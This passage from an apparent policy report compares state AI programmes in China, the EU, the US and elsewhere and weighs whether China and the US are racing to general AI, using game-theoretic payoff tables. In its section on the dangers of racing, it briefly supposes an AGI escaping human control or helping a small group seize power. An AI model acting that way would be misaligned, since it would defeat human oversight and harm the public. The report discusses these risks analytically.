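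MICrONS is also a useful precedent for China's brain mappers. Its scientists published their map of more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections in 2025. The map was a major achievement in neuroscience, but the leading AI systems of 2026 were still built around LLMs and made no obvious use of it. Researchers may need much longer to learn from it. China's planners are also betting that brain maps will help AI research, and the brains they want to map are far larger than the cubic millimetre that MICrONS covered.

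### Europe's brain project and its gigafactories

The closest foreign match to the China Brain Project is the European Union's Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023. Its founders planned three branches: future neuroscience, future medicine and future computing. China's "one body, two wings" plan has the same three parts.

The European project's first leader, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, had the bolder aim of simulating a whole human brain on a supercomputer. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter complaining that the project was too narrow and badly run. After a mediator's review, the project's managers changed the leadership and gave more weight to shared tools for researchers.

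The results included detailed brain atlases, simulation software and an online research service called EBRAINS. The project also paid for two brain-like computers. SpiNNaker, in Manchester, connects a million small processors that exchange spikes. BrainScaleS, in Heidelberg, uses analogue circuits that behave like neurons but run much faster. Another team built software to connect simulated brain circuits to virtual robot bodies, so the project also covered a form of embodied AI.

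The Human Brain Project cost about 600 million euros, of which the EU paid roughly 400 million. In its only 2021 call for brain research proposals, China's science ministry offered about as much as the EU's entire share, so China is spending faster.

Ten years of European work produced better tools for studying the brain and some interesting computers, but no general AI. The EU hadn't asked for general AI, so it would be unfair to call the project a failure for not producing it. The result is still a reason to doubt that China will have a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" by 2030, unless officials accept a modest version. The Chinese project does have a better start, because it can build on the European tools.

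Europe's newer plans rely on ordinary computing. The European Commission wants to build AI "gigafactories", very large data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. Its first plan, in February 2025, was for four or five, with a fund of 20 billion euros. By November 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was speaking of seven, for about 30 billion euros. Public bodies and private investors would share the cost.

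Gigafactories are for training and running very large models, including the most advanced ones. That makes them the nearest European counterpart to Stargate, though they cost a small fraction as much and use much more public money. The plan takes the same technical approach as American companies. The EU's more unusual ideas, such as the "Awareness Inside" call, have had much smaller budgets, in the tens of millions of euros.

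### Russia, South Korea, Japan and Britain

**Russia** has the clearest official text of the four. In an October 2019 decree, President Vladimir Putin approved a national AI strategy that makes creating "universal (strong) artificial intelligence" an aim of basic research. The strategy describes this as AI that can solve various tasks, think, interact and adapt as a person does. It also lists routes to it, including systems that teach themselves new tasks and algorithms that imitate biological decision-making, even that of bee swarms and ant colonies.

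China's State Council had published nothing as direct by then. But the Russian strategy specifies no funding for strong AI, and Russian laboratories have not come close to the leading American or Chinese models since. A country can include AGI in its top-level strategy while committing almost no money to it, which is a good reason not to give too much weight to one clause of a Chinese plan.

**South Korea** came closer to funding AGI by name. In early 2025 its science ministry said it would seek approval for a research programme on the core technology of AGI, worth about 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million). The proposed budget is many times the total of the Chinese funding calls that name general AI. A more prominent effort followed in August 2025, when the ministry chose five teams to compete to build Korean foundation models, with regular reviews to eliminate the weakest. That effort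 aims to catch up with the best existing models using conventional methods.

**Japan**'s most ambitious public goal for AI comes close to describing AGI, though it doesn't use the term. Goal 3 of its Moonshot programme, which the government adopted in 2020, is to have robots by 2050 that learn autonomously, "evolve themselves in intelligence" and act alongside people. Officials expect these robots to match or exceed people's physical abilities. The government set up a fund of 100 billion yen (about $900 million at the time) for all the Moonshot goals, most of which are unrelated to AI. A programme director oversees each goal and a portfolio of research teams. China's plan for embodied AI covers far more companies and cities, but it sets no comparable date for a robot that improves its own intelligence.

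**Britain** named AGI in its 2021 national AI strategy, but as a long-term risk that the government took seriously. The government funds some brain-like computing. For example, a research centre led by Aston University received 5.6 million pounds to develop computers modelled on the brain, mainly because they could use much less energy. Xu and Poo gave the same reason for borrowing from the brain.

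### The programmes side by side

The table leaves out secret research, which could be large in the United States and China. It also mixes money that governments have spent with money they have only planned or requested.

| Programme | Names AGI or an equivalent? | Who pays | Routes | Sum and period | Who directs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: national plans and megaprojects | Yes, as general AI to "explore" and a brain-inspired general system to "build" | Central government, with local and company money | LLMs, brain-like AI, embodied AI, AI for science | No reliable total | Ministries and the NSFC, under the Party |
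| US: commission's proposal | Yes | Federal government, through contracts | Left open | No sum | Left open |
| US: Genesis Mission | No | Energy Department | Scientific models, agents, supercomputers | $159 million in October 2026 awards; $1.2 billion requested for 2027 | Energy Secretary and president's science adviser |
| US: AI Futures committee | Yes, as something to prepare for | Pentagon | None | Report due January 2027 | Senior defence officials |
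| US: Stargate | OpenAI's aim, not the state's | Private investors | Data centres, mostly for LLMs | $500 billion planned over four years | OpenAI and SoftBank |
| EU: Human Brain Project | No, but brain-like computing | EU and research partners | Brain models, brain-like chips, virtual robots | About €600 million, 2013–2023 | Scientists, with EU oversight |
| EU: gigafactories | Very large models | EU, member states and companies | Data centres | About €30 billion planned | Commission and industrial consortia |
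| Russia: 2019 strategy | Yes, as "strong" AI | Not specified for this aim | Imitation of living systems, self-learning | No separate sum | Federal government |
| South Korea: AGI proposal | Yes | Government | Core AGI technology | About 1 trillion won proposed | Science ministry |
| Japan: Moonshot Goal 3 | Robots that "evolve themselves in intelligence" | Government | Embodied AI | Share of a 100 billion yen fund; goal for 2050 | Programme director |

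### What is distinctive about China

State direction alone doesn't set China apart. The US Genesis Mission is more tightly organised than China's work on general AI. One minister is in charge of it, a deputy runs it and 17 laboratories must take part, whereas no single body is responsible for general AI in China. China's government has more ways to influence companies, however, through its banks, investment funds and subsidies, while Washington has relied heavily on a voluntary accord in its recent dealings with leading AI companies. But China's tools support the whole AI industry, so they are better evidence of an industrial policy than of a general AI programme.

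Every route on CSET's list has also had public funding outside China, so the breadth of China's funding is not unique either. DARPA paid for brain-like chips and child-like learning, and has funded brain-computer interfaces for decades. The EU paid for brain simulation and virtual robots, and Japan for machines that learn through a body. But these programmes had separate purposes, and several have ended. In China, all the routes are active and appear in the same national plans. Beijing's city government has also described embodied and brain-like AI as "new paths" to general AI, whereas foreign agencies usually promised cheaper chips, better medicine or more reliable robots.

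China is the only country in the table with both a current national plan that names general AI and a state-supported institute, BIGAI, whose stated mission is to reach AGI by a route other than LLMs. Russia's plan also names general AI, but Russia has no comparable institute. US companies are pursuing AGI with vastly more money, but the US government has not adopted their goal. South Korea might have come closest if its proposal had become its main AI programme.

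The Chinese funding calls that name general AI total about $20 million, less than two average Phase II awards from the Genesis Mission. BIGAI's own budget is not public and could be many times that amount. Unless it is, China stands out more for making general AI a stated national aim than for its documented spending on it.

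## Whether China and the United States are in a race to general AI

News reports routinely call the contest between China and the United States a race. In September 2026 Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) had the two countries "racing to develop increasingly powerful models". But rivals can compete for decades without a finish line, as carmakers do. The two countries are in a race to general AI only if three things are true:

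1. Both want the same end.
2. Each thinks that finishing first matters greatly.
3. Each speeds up because of the other.

Governments and companies should be assessed separately because they want different things. The leading companies come fairly close to meeting all three conditions, although their closest rivals are often in their own country. The two governments are competing hard over chips and models, but neither has organised its policy around reaching AGI first.

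### How far apart the models are

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an LLM with 2.8 trillion parameters (Shen, 2026, *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). Moonshot said K3 was comparable to the best American models. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), put China about six to eight months behind the United States. He cited a joint American and British government assessment that K3 was about six months behind in cyber capabilities.

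Other estimates from the second half of 2026 vary widely:

- In July, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for the shortfall in performance in June. It had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year.
- In August, an article in the state-run press, China Daily's *Chinese AI strengthening economic resilience* (2026), described a gap of six to twelve months as "largely closed".
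- In September, a Mozilla report put China's open models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.
- In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could reach nine months.
- In December, Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points below the top closed models on one widely used index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

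Some of this disagreement comes from measuring the gap in different units. A percentage gap in test scores shrinks as the leader approaches full marks, even if the leader is still improving at things the test doesn't cover. A gap in months avoids that problem, but it depends on which ability the tester picks. Both measures leave out models that companies have built but not released.

A further problem is distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. The White House has accused Moonshot of doing this to American models. McGuire adds that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude. This suggests distillation, but a model could also pick up the habit from Claude's answers on public websites. China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejected the accusation in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's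 Question* (2026) and argued that distillation is common in both countries.

If the accusation is right, Chinese companies are less able to take the lead than their test scores suggest. Distillation can bring a developer close to the best existing model, but it helps much less in overtaking that model.

### What 2,185 EFLOPS means

China had 2,185 EFLOPS of "intelligent computing capacity" at the end of June 2026, according to an official quoted in Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). One EFLOPS is a quintillion (10¹⁸) calculations per second.

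Xinhua doesn't give the precision of those calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 1,000 trillion calculations per second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. The Chinese total is equivalent to about 2.2 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit calculations, as they usually do, or about 1.1 million if they counted 8-bit ones.

The total also includes old and idle chips. Training a leading model requires many good chips that can exchange data very quickly, and thousands of small data centres are a poor substitute.

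A count of data centres inside China probably also leaves out some of the most important chips. Alvin Wang Graylin, who reported from Shanghai's World AI Conference for Asia Society, found that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners abroad. The White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand.

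### Do chip controls push China towards brain-like AI?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, though it later allowed some, including Nvidia's H200. In March 2025 it also added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Huang Tiejun's institute, to its "Entity List" of organisations to which suppliers can't send American technology without a licence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke write in The Wire China that the listing has made cooperation on AI governance harder.

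The US Commerce Department held off adding more than 100 other Chinese companies to a list in June 2026, according to a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre. The request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai was to be taken off such lists.

The controls make work harder for Chinese developers. People who work with Huawei's AI chips told Graylin that the chips are about two generations behind the best foreign ones, and engineers spend a lot of time adapting models to them. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD links up to 8,192 of them so that they work almost like one computer.

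American chip controls came too late to have started China's effort in brain-like AI, although a chip shortage would be a sensible reason to spend more on it, since it may need less computing. The brain project was already years old when the main controls began, and the science ministry's large 2021 call came a year before them. Earlier American sanctions on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei may have influenced that call, but not the original decision.

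The controls could still have increased funding for brain-inspired AI later. The NSFC's 2024 warning about computing power supports this possibility, but its 2025 programme offered more for a new large model than for brain-inspired AI. The brain project's 2026 topics are unpublished and may show a shift.

Asia Society's contributors describe Chinese companies responding to export controls by renting chips abroad, building bigger clusters and making LLMs more efficient. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese companies take a leaner approach than American ones but use the same kind of model. The controls have clearly encouraged cheaper LLMs, but there is little sign so far that they have moved much money into spiking networks.

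The US chip export controls of October 2022 may have shifted Chinese funding toward brain-like AI. A convincing test would compare the share of grants going to brain-like AI before and after that date, both in China and in a country that can buy all the chips it wants. If the share rose only in China, the controls would be a likely cause.

### China's own export controls

China has also begun to restrict exports of its AI technology. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) to add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of export bans and restrictions, and they took comments until 15 November. Until the final rules take effect, exporters must register before they sell these technologies abroad, license them for use there or let a foreign owner take control of them.

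The draft treats different kinds of export differently:

- **Banned.** Companies could not export AI techniques for generating malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence.
- **Licensed.** A company would need permission to install a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad.
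- **Easier licences.** Approval would be almost automatic for open-source releases and for Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad.
- **Exempt.** Foreigners could go on using Chinese models through websites, apps and other online services. Technology that is already public would be exempt too.

This is much narrower than a ban on open models. Within a week, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

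The commerce ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that the rules were meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and were not directed at any country. Rivalry probably matters too. In July, when officials were still discussing limits with companies, Hsiao (2026) pointed out in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* that the limits would mirror recent American moves. The US Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using two AI models in June, according to the Shenzhen bulletin. China also blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

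At the same time, China is offering to share AI with friendly countries. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 16 July. The reported members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. The organization focuses on training, data and computing for developing countries, and the draft export rules would give its members easier access to Chinese technology.

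Graylin thinks China is partly motivated by competition with the West over standards, but also that the organisation's work would overlap usefully with the United Nations' plans. Either way, this is a contest for users and influence, which a country could win without building AGI.

### Testing the two governments

| Condition | Governments | Leading companies |
|---|---|---|
| Same end | Leadership in AI, but not clearly AGI | Mostly yes |
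| Finishing first matters greatly | More in Washington than in Beijing | Yes for several American companies, less clear for Chinese ones |
| Each speeds up because of the other | Yes for chips, little sign for AGI | Partly, but domestic rivals matter more |

Both governments want to lead in AI. China's current Five-Year Plan lists general AI as something to "explore", while the US government has received a proposal for a state programme on general AI but has not adopted it. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found the Trump administration more interested in keeping American technology dominant around the world than in general AI.

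**The importance of being first.** American officials often describe AI as a contest with one winner. Chinese policy has included the phrase "first-mover advantage" since 2017, but officials have since set target dates for adopting AI, not for achieving AGI. Loke, writing for Asia Society, interprets Xi's emphasis on openness as rejecting the idea that a few months' lead could be decisive. Openness also suits a country that is behind, so Beijing might value secrecy more if it took the lead.

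The easiest condition to meet is that each country speeds up because of the other. American chip controls gave China a strong reason to build its own chips faster, and both countries now restrict some AI exports. But these measures apply to AI as a whole, not general AI specifically. In September 2026 the two governments also set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The dialogue doesn't rule out a race, since the United States and the Soviet Union also talked during theirs.

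### Testing the companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect to build AGI or something like it, and DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have similar aims. The Chinese developers Graylin met define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by its ability to do economically valuable work, so the two sides' aims are closer than descriptions of AGI as a godlike machine suggest.

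Some American companies have thought that being first would be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes an investor presentation in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". That hasn't happened, since Chinese companies are still within months of the leaders. Chinese developers have less reason to think that being first is decisive, because they have repeatedly caught up after starting late.

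The third condition is only partly true. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the threat of Chinese AGI to lobby against regulation. OpenAI would have to worry about Anthropic and Google even if every Chinese laboratory closed. But Chinese models do affect American decisions. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also say that the success of China's open models had already led OpenAI and others to reconsider what they release.

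The distinction between state and company is also becoming less clear in China. Graylin reports that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and that its investors expect the state to support it. A state shareholder could push DeepSeek towards AGI, or towards useful products and Chinese chips, but so far the stake is not evidence of either.

### The argument that America must race

Supporters of racing don't all need to believe that China has a secret AGI project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct their argument from four assumptions:

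1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while others lack it will have a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate everyone else.
3. It matters greatly for a country's security who gets that advantage.
4. Some other country is racing, or probably will.

The second assumption rests on the idea, which Hannas and colleagues also raised, that AI able to improve itself could make a small lead permanent. Amadori and colleagues describe how the leading country might then use its systems to design weapons and defences that rivals can't match, perhaps even defences against nuclear missiles. If they are right, a lead of six months could matter enormously.

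Two other reasons to hurry don't depend on China. AGI might cure diseases and make people richer, and every year of delay would postpone those benefits. Researchers may also need very capable models to learn how to make them safe.

McGuire recommends cutting Chinese companies off from American computing power. This would slow China down without requiring American companies to speed up. It could even allow more caution, because a company with a two-year lead can use some of that time for safety tests. But Chinese developers told Graylin that the controls make safety worse in China, because laboratories short of chips cut back on testing. The developers have an obvious interest in saying so, though thorough testing does use a lot of computing power.

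### How belief in a race can create one

The fourth assumption can become true because governments act on it. Suppose officials in Washington wrongly conclude that Beijing is racing, so they relax safety rules and fund a crash programme. Officials in Beijing see the programme, fear that the United States will dominate China, and start their own, which gives Washington the evidence it lacked at the beginning.

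Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way. They pointed out that governments were investing fairly little in the most advanced AI, that researchers still moved between countries and that many leading models were open. Some of this evidence is weaker now, because China has proposed limits on exporting models and taken a stake in DeepSeek. But K3 is open, and neither government has started a crash programme for AGI.

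Dismissing the possibility of a race could also be harmful, because the United States could lose valuable time if Beijing really were racing in secret. The danger that belief in a race could be self-fulfilling is a good reason to check the evidence carefully, but it isn't evidence for or against a race.

### “Against racing to AGI”

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is bad even for the likely winner. For most of their case, they accept their opponents' assumption that AGI may come soon and consider only a country's own interest.

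The first argument against racing to AGI is that it is more dangerous than its supporters think. An AGI might escape human control, but even one that obeyed its owners could help a small group seize power. A country that expected to lose might start a war to stop a rival from building AGI. Rapid disruption might cause institutions to collapse, or people might gradually hand over control to machines. Technical safety research mainly addresses the risk of an AGI escaping control, while the other dangers require laws, treaties and time for societies to adapt.

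Nuclear weapons make this worse. A country whose AI could find an enemy's submarines might be tempted to strike first, and the enemy would have to be ready to launch on less reliable warnings.

Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are much less useful if competitive pressure keeps a company from stopping when a model fails one.

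They then question how much a winner would gain. A country with a slightly better AI may not be able to dominate the country with the second-best one. A large lead is also hard to keep, because a rival could steal the model, copy some of its abilities by distillation or sabotage the data centre. The dispute over K3 supports this point, because if the American accusations are true, a company can stay within months of the leaders partly by learning from their models.

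The authors summarise the choice in a table of payoffs, in which higher numbers are better for a country:

| What happens | In the usual argument for racing | After their changes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 each | 3 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the one that races, 0 for the other | 3 for the one that races, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the usual argument, a country does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. With the changed numbers, a country gains nothing by racing while its rival holds back.

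The paper discusses two alternatives, deterrence and cooperation. Under deterrence, countries would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence. The paper argues that this might buy time but could also lead to war, and it favors international agreements with inspections and penalties. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a later paper that Dung co-wrote, discusses why self-interest could lead countries to agree to a moratorium on superintelligence.

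### Objections to the paper

In the changed table, racing is never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races (1 instead of 0). A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore still race.

The best reply in the paper is that a country's choice affects what its rival does. Suppose that if America races, China is 90 percent likely to race too. America can then expect 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 points from racing. If America holds back, it gets 3 points if China also holds back and none if China races. Holding back is therefore better for America only if it lowers the chance that China races from 90 percent to below 60 percent.

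Cooperation could make restraint more attractive. The authors expect it to bring benefits of its own. If these raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, America should hold back whenever it thought China less than 50 percent likely to race. The authors meant only the order of the numbers to matter, so these percentages are illustrative, but they show why judging China's intentions correctly is important.

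**Countries may race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off.** *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this mathematically by comparing the value of leading, L, with the value of following, F. A country afraid of its rival goes ahead whenever L is greater than F, whereas a sensible investor would go ahead only if L were above zero. If leading is worth −1 and following is worth −3, both countries race, even though the outcome is bad for both.

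In this model, voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave L and F unchanged. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree, since they want penalties that deter cheating, but they admit that there are few concrete proposals for penalties strong enough to do so. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), the underlying difficulty is that a government can regulate competing companies at home, but rules between states are much harder to enforce.

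China might race to build general AI whatever America does. The paper doesn't say whether America should race in that case, because it treats certainty about China's choice as unrealistic. That is reasonable for now, but it leaves the hardest case open, and an answer would become urgent if Beijing moved its best chips and researchers into one closed project.

**The race may be mostly between American companies.** The payoff table has only two players, the United States and China. If their governments agreed to hold back but did nothing else, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still have reasons to hurry. An agreement would work only if each government also restrained its own companies. The United States could start restraining its companies by law without waiting for China, though it might lose part of its lead.
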